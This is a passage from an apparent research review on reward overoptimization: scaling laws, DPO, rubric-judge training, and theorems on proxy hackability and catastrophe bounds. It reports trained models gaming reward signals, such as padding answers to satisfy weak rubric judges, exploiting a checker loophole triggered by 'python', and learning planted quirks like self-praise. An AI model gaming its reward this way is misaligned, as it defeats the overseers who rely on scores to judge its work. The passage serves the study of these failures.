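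Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results out to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker because, although they fitted it to the early part of each run and checked it on the rest, they had chosen its form after seeing the data. It also has an infinite slope at $d=0$, which they acknowledged is probably wrong. They kept the formula because the alternatives with a finite slope extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, even though that was the quantity being optimized.

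The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ for reinforcement learning hardly changed. Training on more comparisons also helped, but less regularly, and proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

The main reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score at any given KL distance stayed the same, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It raised the proxy score at that distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers said, in reply to readers' questions online, that this result was sensitive to hyperparameters and that they trusted it less than their others.

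The researchers also tried to connect the coefficients to the Goodhart variants. The proxy score rose roughly linearly with $d$, and they interpreted the difference between its slope and $\alpha$ as the regressional part, the share of optimization that went into selecting noise. They attributed $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart, as the policy moved away from the responses on which the proxy was trained. When one reader doubted that the effects separate so neatly, the researchers replied that some of the regressional part can be separated cleanly, but agreed that the rest is blurry.

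This reading does yield a prediction about collecting fresh comparisons during training. Suppose developers train a new reward model $k$ times, each time moving a distance $d/k$, with the same coefficients throughout and distances that add up. The total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Bigl(\alpha - \beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\Bigr) = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d) + \beta d\ln k.$$

The extra term contains $\beta$ but not $\alpha$, so refreshing the reward model should reduce the extremal loss and leave the regressional loss unchanged. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily large $k$, since that would imply unlimited gains.

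Gao and colleagues warned that the laws might break down once models become capable enough to manipulate the proxy. They also warned that a gold model captures only the gap between a proxy and its labels, leaving out any gap between the labels and what people want.

### Direct preference methods

The 2022 experiments studied policies that exploit a separate reward model, which direct preference optimization (DPO) does not have. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimization still occurs without one. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint. They replaced the gold model with GPT-4 and measured quality by how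 often it preferred the trained model's summary to one from the dataset.

Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. Many runs with a loose constraint peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse, even though they had not seen any example twice. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

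The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in $K$. A quadratic in $d$, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore favour measuring distance by the square root of the KL divergence, but they provide little evidence about which of these two formulas is right.

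The cause is also different. In RLHF, the policy generates new responses and finds some that the reward model scores wrongly. A direct method never scores new responses. Its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses in each pair compare with their starting values, so it doesn't determine the probability of any other response. Suppose there are three possible responses, the starting policy gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. A policy that gives these two responses 50% each minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives them 5% each and puts 90% on the third, which is in none of the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem with a single preference pair and found that all three methods moved probability onto responses outside the data.

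A larger policy declined less here, whereas Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. These findings may be compatible, because the policy in a direct method is also the implicit reward model, and Gao and colleagues found less overoptimization with larger reward models.

### Reasoning training without the KL penalty

Developers removed the KL penalty from much of their reasoning training in 2025. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for such training, gives the usual argument. RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point, but a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning moves far anyway, so the restriction serves no purpose. The recipe also replaces the reward model with an answer checker, because reward models are prone to reward hacking. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*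 (2026) also switches off the KL penalty, in both the reward and the loss.

Dropping the penalty alone doesn't put training outside the scope of the 2022 results, because the main runs behind those curves had no penalty either. Replacing the learned reward model with a checker matters more. If the checker is exact, the proxy reward equals the true reward on that task, so one can't fall while the other rises. If the checker has a loophole that the policy can find, accuracy can collapse almost to zero, as it did with the "python" trigger in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. The 2022 curves bent gently because the learned reward model became gradually less reliable away from its training data, but a checker with a loophole need not fail gradually.

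Some researchers did find that removing the penalty caused problems. In *APO* (2025), a model that handles images and text learned reasoning tasks faster without the penalty, but it did consistently worse on general benchmarks, and its reasoning also began to decline as the model drifted from its starting point. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training without the penalty easily collapsed, and that a coefficient of just 0.0001 prevented this. Neither finding contradicts the claim that a penalty is equivalent to early stopping, because that claim concerned a single gold score for instruction-following, which could not reflect the loss of an unrelated skill.

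*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a theoretical reason for keeping the KL penalty. When the reward is 0 or 1, every policy that produces only correct answers gets the maximum, however narrow or strange those answers are, so the reward alone doesn't determine which of these policies training reaches. With the penalty, there is a single optimal policy. It raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so correct answers keep their relative frequencies. As the penalty weakens, this optimum approaches the starting policy restricted to correct answers. If the starting policy was right with probability $p$, the KL divergence between that limit and the starting policy is $\ln(1/p)$, or 4.6 nats for a problem it solved 1% of the time. Without a penalty, a policy can move much further from the starting policy and get the same reward.

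### Rubrics and judges

Rubric rewards reintroduced a learned judge, and the overoptimization pattern from 2022 returned. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the rubric judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on a separate medical benchmark and had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers. Claude, which cost about twenty times as much, served as the gold model.

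The gold and proxy scores both rose at first. Around step 240 the gold score peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions the gold score fell much more steeply, dropping about 22 points from its peak by step 600. Late in that run, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every one reached the length limit.

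Claude's grades can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues note that a constant bias in the gold judge would shift its curve up or down but couldn't change the curve's direction. A bias that grows as the policy changes could, which is why they also examined the criteria on which the judges disagreed. In nearly all of these disagreements, the cheaper judge gave credit and Claude did not.

Their remedy was to drop a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion always earned reward. On science questions, dropping about half of the criteria raised the average gold score over steps 400–600 from 50.4% to 57.4%. The peak rose much less, from 67.5% to 69.8%. These results don't quite fit the 2022 formulas, in which a smaller $\beta$ with $\alpha$ fixed slows the decline but also makes the peak later and higher. All three science runs peaked near step 200. Yang and colleagues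 plotted their scores against training steps and ran almost every setting once, so this is only weak evidence that two coefficients aren't enough to describe the curves.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, varied the quality of the judge instead. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, and compared the judge's grades with those of a panel of three stronger models. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, while with GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

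HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, showed the same pattern. Under the weak judge, the model's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. All of these runs included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, so a penalty of that size didn't prevent the decline. When the weak-judge experiment was repeated with 14 and 32 billion parameter models, undeserved credit grew by much the same amount, which fits the weak effect of policy size found in 2022.

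The strong judge did not solve the problem that Gao and colleagues had left out of their design. On medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it graded by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it compared answers without one. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the rubric weight, so adding material usually raised the score. A study that used the rubric as its gold standard would have counted this run as a success.

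Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the uncertainty about the gold score by building a known flaw into the reward. They added a bonus for a quirk, such as self-praise or particular words, to an ordinary judge's score and tracked the two parts separately while training Qwen3-4B. In six of eight settings, the total kept rising while the judge's score levelled off or fell. This divergence began between steps 68 and 478, and it began earlier for quirks that tended to accompany good answers at the start of training. On instruction-following tasks, it began at about step 116 for particular words and about step 478 for self-praise. In the other two settings, the policy never learned the quirk, perhaps because its responses rarely showed it.

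### A theorem for the rise

For four years these curves were observations without much theory behind them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on how much true reward optimization can gain. In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Any given prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the responses relevant. The developers have $M$ comparisons between responses, and the starting policy chooses without any knowledge of the rewards. If the trained policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is at most $K$, its average gain $\Delta$ satisfies

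$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first half of the limit, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, has a short proof.

1. Imagine two worlds with the same rewards and the same comparisons. In one the trained policy chooses a response $J$, in the other the starting policy does. Only the choice rule differs, so the KL divergence between the two worlds is the average divergence between the policies, which is at most $K$.
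2. For any two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any quantity $f$, $\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) + \ln\mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$. Roughly, if $P$ is close to $Q$, then $f$ can only have a high average under $P$ if it is sometimes high under $Q$.
3. Let $P$ be the world of the trained policy, $Q$ that of the starting policy, and $f = t(R_J-\mu)$ for some positive number $t$, where $R_J$ is the chosen response's reward. The starting policy ignores the rewards, so under $Q$ the quantity $R_J-\mu$ is an ordinary normal draw and $\mathbb{E}_Q[e^f] = e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. The inequality becomes $t\Delta \le K + t^2\sigma^2/2$.
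4. Divide by $t$ to get $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where both terms equal $\sigma\sqrt{K/2}$. Their sum is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

For best-of-n sampling, the table shows how tight the limit is by comparing it with the average gain from picking the truly best of $n$ normal draws, both in units of $\sigma$.

| Draws | KL divergence (nats) | Limit $\sqrt{2K}$ | Average best draw |
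|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

Best-of-1,000 gains about $3.2\sigma$ with a perfect proxy and less with an imperfect one. No policy at the same distance could average more than about $3.4\sigma$.

The proof doesn't depend on a reward model, a training algorithm or a KL penalty. It uses the normal distribution only in step 3, which also works for any reward whose exponential average is no larger. For a reward between 0 and 1, such as a checker's verdict, a standard result allows $\sigma = 1/2$, which gives a limit of $\sqrt{K/2}$. Raising accuracy on a problem from 50% to 90% takes at least 0.37 nats, and the limit at that distance is a gain of 43 percentage points, close to the actual 40. Raising it from 1% to 90% takes at least 3.82 nats, where the limit is 138 points. That limit is useless because no policy can gain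 more than 100 points.

The theorem also implies that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning can't be correct close to $d=0$ if true rewards are roughly normally distributed. The formula's curve has infinite slope at $d=0$, so it rises above the theorem's limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2}\,d$ there. Gao and colleagues suspected that the formula was wrong in this region.

The second half of the limit comes from the data. The comparisons contain at most $2M$ responses and provide no information about any others. About $2pM$ of these responses are relevant to a given prompt, so on average a policy can do no better than the best of $2pM$ normal draws. This ceiling rises very slowly. With $p=0.01$, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises it from $2.9\sigma$ to $4.2\sigma$. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the distance budget $K$ in line with $\ln(pM)$, though nobody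 knows $p$ for a real dataset. They also prove that a suitable set of comparisons, starting policy and proxy can come within a constant factor of the limit.

The theorem's limit is flat past $K=\ln(1+2pM)$, so it allows true reward to fall but doesn't imply that it will. In this model, the best available proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons. A policy that maximizes that proxy never loses true reward on average when its budget grows, because it can leave the extra budget unused. A decline therefore requires a proxy that uses the data less well, as a fitted neural network presumably does.

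### What the 2026 experiments tested

Aouad and colleagues tested the part of their law that concerns data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. For proxies, they trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drawn from up to 1,000 prompts. For each proxy they took 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, tried best-of-n at many values of $n$, and recorded the highest gold score reached. They examined how that peak grew with $M$.

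A straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 97.0% to 99.2% of the variation when the labels had no noise, and about 95 to 96% with realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy without noise, it explained 99.2%, while a line in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3% and a line in $M$ explained 57.1%. The returns to extra comparisons therefore diminish very quickly.

It is less certain whether they follow $\sqrt{\ln M}$ in particular. A line in $\ln M$ explained 99.0% in the same case, and with noisy labels it fit very slightly better than the square root for the smallest proxy. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ only rises from about 2.5 to 3.6, and the two functions are almost linearly related over such a short range. The square root fit better for the larger proxies when the labels were noiseless. The gold scores were visibly skewed in the four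 prompts the researchers examined, so the law seems to hold despite some departure from the normal distribution.

Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy in these tests. They used best-of-n and also reweighted the same 8,192 responses to imitate the ideal outcome of training with a KL penalty. Both methods are limited to responses that the starting policy has already generated. PPO and GRPO change the policy step by step and may lead to responses that the starting policy would almost never have produced, where a proxy is likely to be least reliable. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

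### Coefficients and distances

The rise and eventual fall has survived the changes in training well. It has appeared under PPO, three direct preference losses and GRPO with judges. But the prediction is rather hard to refute, because a run that shows no decline may have ended too early. This could be true of the strong-judge runs and of the settings in which the policy never found a planted quirk.

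The coefficients have not carried over to later work. In 2022 they already depended on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of data. Rafailov and colleagues had to fit new ones to win rates, and none can be derived from Yang and colleagues' curves because those are plotted against steps. A developer in 2026 can expect a peak but can't use the published values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to predict where it will be.

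KL divergence is not a reliable way to compare the amount of optimization across different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak gold score.

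Long reasoning makes KL divergence a worse measure of optimization, because the divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token. A shift of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens, at which point the limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ allows a gain of about $14\sigma$. The theorem still holds for such a model, but the divergence is no longer much help in judging how strongly the policy has optimized its proxy.

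Mahmoud and colleagues tried a different distance, between the policy as it normally answers and the same policy with the rubric in its prompt. They estimated it from the policy's own probabilities, without a gold judge. Within each of their four main runs, this distance closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, including the two weak-judge runs where the panel's score peaked much earlier.

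## Theorems about optimizing an imperfect objective

Researchers have to refit the coefficients of an overoptimization curve for each new training method. Theorems about optimizing an imperfect objective avoid this because they need no measurements. They involve an objective, a set of outcomes or policies, and an optimizer, but no neural network or training algorithm. That makes them easy to keep citing as training methods change, but their assumptions about the optimizer and the proxy's errors can hold for one training pipeline and not the next.

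### Leaving out something people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. Increasing any attribute raises the person's utility but uses more of a limited resource that all the attributes share. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

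Their first theorem is that if the optimization converges, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the optimization had not converged.

Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, with a utility of 16. The best state has every attribute at 5, for a utility of 20. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, and the recommender shifts resources evenly, it passes through this best state and continues to 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at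 the start.

That loss is modest because the floors are at zero. The second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. The feasible states above any given utility level must form a closed and bounded set. This condition is necessary and sufficient for every incomplete proxy to eventually drive utility below any chosen level, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Loosely, the condition means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. It usually holds because of diminishing returns. If a unit of revenue always made up for a unit of lost well-being, and used the same amount of the resource, the robot could trade one for the other forever without lowering utility.

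Some of the evidence from rubric training seems to fit this model. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, for example, medical answers became more complete but less relevant and less accurate. The "python" trigger in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments worked differently, because the true reward there had only one attribute, so no attribute could be traded for another.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work. If the robot holds the unmentioned attributes constant, a suitably chosen proxy can rise only when utility does, but the robot would have to know what not to disturb. Alternatively, the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. This improves utility as long as the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the attributes much between updates. Reflection did roughly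 this when it revised its judges' rubrics in the middle of runs. However, the theorem assumes that the person sees every attribute when choosing the next proxy, while Reflection was responding to hacks as the model found them.

### Ranking every policy correctly

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study when a proxy reward is safe however training proceeds. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Their main theorem is that, over the set of all stochastic policies, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same value or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. Therefore, no useful simplification of the true reward is safe in this sense.

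The reason is that a policy's expected reward is a linear function of its visit counts, which are how often it takes each action in each situation. If two linear functions don't point in the same direction, there is always some direction in which one rises and the other falls. If the set of policies has any volume, it contains a small step in that direction. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, because those sets have volume too.

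Even when a checker makes no mistakes, a change in policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Suppose a coding prompt has three possible responses: a program that fails its tests, a plain program that passes, and an elegant program that passes. The designers value them at 0, 1 and 2, and the tests score them 0, 1 and 1. A policy that writes the elegant program 60% of the time and the failing program otherwise has a true reward of 1.2 and a proxy reward of 0.6. Switching to a policy that always writes the plain program raises the proxy reward to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1.

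Unhackable proxies seem easier to find when the set of policies is finite. If a household robot's owner values three clean rooms equally, and each of the robot's policies cleans a fixed set of rooms, a proxy that rewards cleaning only two of the rooms is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above two other clean rooms. Skalse and colleagues stated that any finite set containing two distinguishable policies has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. If there are only two policies and one is truly better, any proxy that distinguishes them either ranks them as the true reward does or reverses the order, which makes it hackable.

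A network stored on a computer has finitely many possible settings, so the finite result technically covers language models. It offers little reassurance, because the proof starts from the true reward and changes it gradually until two policies first tie. The proxy that is guaranteed to exist may therefore be almost identical to the true reward, which nobody can write down.

The theorem is too strict to be a good guide to practice. It counts every misranked pair of policies, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to move from one to the other. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, rewarding "python" ruined the model and rewarding "Let me verify" did almost no harm, yet both checkers count as hackable. Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

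However, even small errors in a proxy can be harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can pursue a goal with a proxy reward of $M$ or remain at a stepping stone towards it, where the proxy reward is only $M/20$. Reaching the goal commits the agent to a long spell in an ordinary state, so staying at the stepping stone gives a higher average reward, and the optimal agent never goes further. This result assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless run. Training tasks for language models end, which limits what a model can gain by stalling.

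Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the unhackable standard "clearly too restrictive". They instead define hacking relative to a reference policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on what that policy does, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the reference policy. Most practical proxies can pass this test in at least some circumstances. The test also takes into account the starting policy, which mattered so much in the experiments on verifier errors.

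### Errors with heavy tails

RLHF limited the damage from a bad proxy by penalizing KL divergence from a reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this fails if the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$. Policies then exist with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average barely changes under these policies.

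The proof constructs the policy by modifying the starting policy. Suppose that under the starting policy the proxy's error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, so an error above 10,000 occurs once in a trillion responses. The constructed policy gives such a response once in a thousand.

- The average proxy reward rises by about $0.001 \times 10{,}000 = 10$, or more.
- The KL divergence is about $0.001 \ln(0.001/10^{-12}) \approx 0.02$ nats.

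If one response in 100,000 has an error above a million, the gain is again at least 10, but the distance $K$ is only about 0.0003 nats. At that distance, the average of a normally distributed true reward can change by at most $0.024\sigma$, according to the limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ from Aouad and colleagues. That limit doesn't cover a heavy-tailed proxy, because its proof requires the average of an exponential to be finite, and for such a proxy it is infinite.

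Light-tailed error helps only when it is also independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty then makes the true reward grow without bound, provided that the true reward has no upper limit. This extends the regressional result from the Goodhart taxonomy. Independence is a demanding assumption, and it isn't enough for errors to average zero. If the proxy is noisy for mediocre responses and exact for the rest, the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses that the proxy overrates, and the true reward stops growing.

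They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normal in most of the tests, with one ambiguous case. A search turned up some strings with unusually high scores, but they were extremely improbable. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The researchers conclude that the overoptimization Gao and colleagues measured probably comes from dependence between error and true reward rather than from heavy tails.

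The change in training removed this theorem's premise. Rewards of 0 or 1 and rubric scores between 0 and 1 are bounded, so they can't have heavy tails. The 2025 recipes therefore rule out catastrophic Goodhart in this narrow sense, even though many of them also dropped the KL penalty that the theorem was about. Training can still collapse, as it did in the "python" runs with a reward of 0 or 1. Heavy tails could also return wherever developers reward an unbounded quantity such as profit. Kwa and colleagues warn that simply capping such a reward would give a trading agent no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

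Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much stronger conclusion from related work by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi. In that work, optimization stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error and can become harmful when the error's tail is heavier. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can measure the error's tail because nobody can write down the true goal. They regard the harmful case as a plausible default and call for a principled limit on optimization. Their argument about measurement is fair for open-ended preferences. But the error's tail could be light even if nobody can measure it, and a pass-or-fail reward limits how far selection can go because no output can score higher than a pass.

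### Objectives that almost guarantee catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent for its objective to be safe. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes. A deontological objective scores the agent's actions directly, as in training a model to imitate people.

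In their model, a true reward function $r^*$ gives each outcome a value between $-1$ and 1. The agent receives a proxy $\hat r$ instead. It knows exactly how likely each outcome is under each policy, and it picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. To say when the result is a catastrophe, they compare it with two baselines:

- The **contemporary value** $V_0$ is the best expected true reward of an uninformed policy, one that contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A robot with a randomly initialized network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm.
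- The **primordial value** $\bar V$ is the expected true reward when a fully capable agent maximizes the best uninformed objective. A superintelligent robot that maximized the output of a random network would rearrange the world for no reason anyone cares about.

They assume the first is much higher than the second, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two.

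The remaining ingredient is the mutual information $I(r^*;\hat r)$, the number of bits that the proxy contains about the true reward. If the designer conveys preferences in a message of fixed length, the message must have at least this many bits. Let $\bar\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the true reward under the best uninformed objective. Let $p$ be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, which is the chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent trying to bring it about would succeed. If the agent's expected true reward reaches the threshold $V^\dagger$, then

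$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d\!\left(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\right),$$

where $d(a\,\|\,b)$ is the KL divergence, here in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities $a$ and $b$. The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, and that the true reward is independent of what the environment makes attainable.

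A simplified version of the proof shows why the bound has this form. Suppose each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and a fraction $\bar V$ are safe.

1. Sort the outcomes at random into $1/p$ groups. Only one group will turn out to be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which.
2. The agent chooses the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in the attainable group. The proxy therefore needs a good first choice in most of the groups.
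3. Without information, a first choice is safe with probability $\bar V$. Raising this to $V^\dagger$ takes at least $d(V^\dagger\,\|\,\bar V)$ bits about the outcomes in that group.
4. Since the outcomes are independent, information about one group is no help with another. The costs add up, and there are $1/p$ of them.

If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the threshold is 0.5, each group requires about 4 bits. If outcomes are attainable one time in a million, the designer needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

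Marklund and colleagues arrive at far larger numbers for a coding agent that runs an energy grid. In their example, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the designer would need a contingency plan with millions or billions of such outcomes. But the theorem counts only the bits needed to find some safe outcome. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, finding one takes about ten bits, however long the record is. The requirement reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are so rare that finding one takes about as much information as writing it out in full.

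They propose limiting the agent's capability. They prove that for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy and a level of optimization at which the agent does better than $V_0$. The agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies and incurs a KL penalty for moving away from that distribution, much as in RLHF. The result requires only that some of these policies be better than others in the true environment. When optimization is very weak, the gain in true reward is proportional to the covariance between the proxy and the true reward across those policies, and even a slightly informative proxy can make that covariance positive. They call the result Goldilocks' law, but it doesn't specify the right amount of optimization for any actual agent.

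The same researchers have also defined catastrophe with a different pair of baselines. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare an agent with the value $V^\emptyset$ of deploying no agent at all, and with the value $V^\perp$ of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

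$$V \le \eta V^\perp + (1-\eta)V^\emptyset.$$

In the gridworld example, $V^\emptyset$ is about 7.8 and $V^\perp$ is 0, so performance is 0.5-catastrophic if it falls below about 3.9. The definition distinguishes a robot that knocks over a vase, which does worse than no robot, from one that destroys a city.

They also point out that the current state of the world contains information about what people want, because people have spent a long time improving it. The theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* doesn't cover proxies that use this information, because it assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment once the true reward is fixed. This assumption excludes an objective such as "leave things roughly as they are".

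### Does a training pipeline meet the conditions?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* states in its abstract that its results "apply to any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines". If this claim is about objectives rather than trained models, the theorem would describe what a sufficiently capable maximizer of such an objective would do, even though no real model maximizes its reward exactly.

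Even so, parts of the pipeline fall outside it by the researchers' definition. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, and distillation teaches it to imitate a teacher word by word, so both are deontological. Reinforcement learning on unit tests fits better because the tests check the resulting code. Xiaomi's reward for some coding tasks multiplied the test result by a score for the model's behaviour, so it mixed the two kinds of objective. Counting every action as part of the outcome would make all these objectives consequentialist, but it would weaken the bound. When the outcome is just the response to a known prompt, a model can produce any response, so attainability is 1 and the designer needs only about 4 bits in the example above.

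With many prompts the bound grows again, since the agent doesn't choose which prompt it gets. But the theorem then assumes that preferences about one prompt give no information about preferences on another. Reward models clearly do generalize across prompts. Aouad and colleagues trained theirs on comparisons from at most 1,000 prompts and still obtained gains on new ones.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second theorem, which groups outcomes into cells so that all outcomes in a cell have the same value. The bound is the same, except that the attainability of the most attainable cell replaces $p$. They argue that this barely helps, because if all the outcomes in a cell are equally attainable, the cell is no easier to reach than any one of them. This is plausible for narrow cells, but a broad cell such as "the grid keeps running and nobody tampers with the sensors"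 contains a vast number of outcomes, and a capable agent could nearly always bring about one of them. If a single cell is attainable half the time, the requirement in the example drops from 4 million bits to 8 bits. The bound therefore depends much more on how broadly human preferences generalize than on any other quantity in the theorem.

Laboratories also change the objective during training. The judges at Reflection and DeepSeek changed during training, and Maier and colleagues describe the sequence of training stages as a blend of partly conflicting objectives. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual updating as a possible remedy, but their theorem doesn't cover it.

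The assumption of an exact maximizer is the furthest from practice. Maier and colleagues list three reasons training fails to fully optimize even a perfectly specified objective: the network can't represent the best policy, the training data are a limited sample, and the algorithm stops before it finds the best setting. The starting policy's coverage also limits optimization. Marklund and colleagues concede in their conclusion that systems trained with early stopping and then frozen don't explicitly optimize such an objective once deployed.

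Their best reply is that each of these protections is a limit on capability that developers are working to remove. A model that plans and searches while it works could find strategies that never came up in training. This is a reasonable concern about future agents, but it also requires the model to pursue its training reward, which is a separate question. The concern doesn't justify applying the theorem to any objective that the industry produces.

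### Can pretraining supply the missing information?

Pretraining exposes a model to an enormous amount of text about what people like, fear and regret, so if designers need millions of bits about human preferences, they may already have them. The clearest dispute about whether they do concerns a different lower bound.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a conversation. There are $N$ agents, some human and some AI, and $M$ objectives, and the agents exchange messages until their estimates of every objective differ by at most $\varepsilon$ with high probability. They are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and want to agree. The lower bound is that for some objectives and some prior beliefs, any method needs on the order of

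$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

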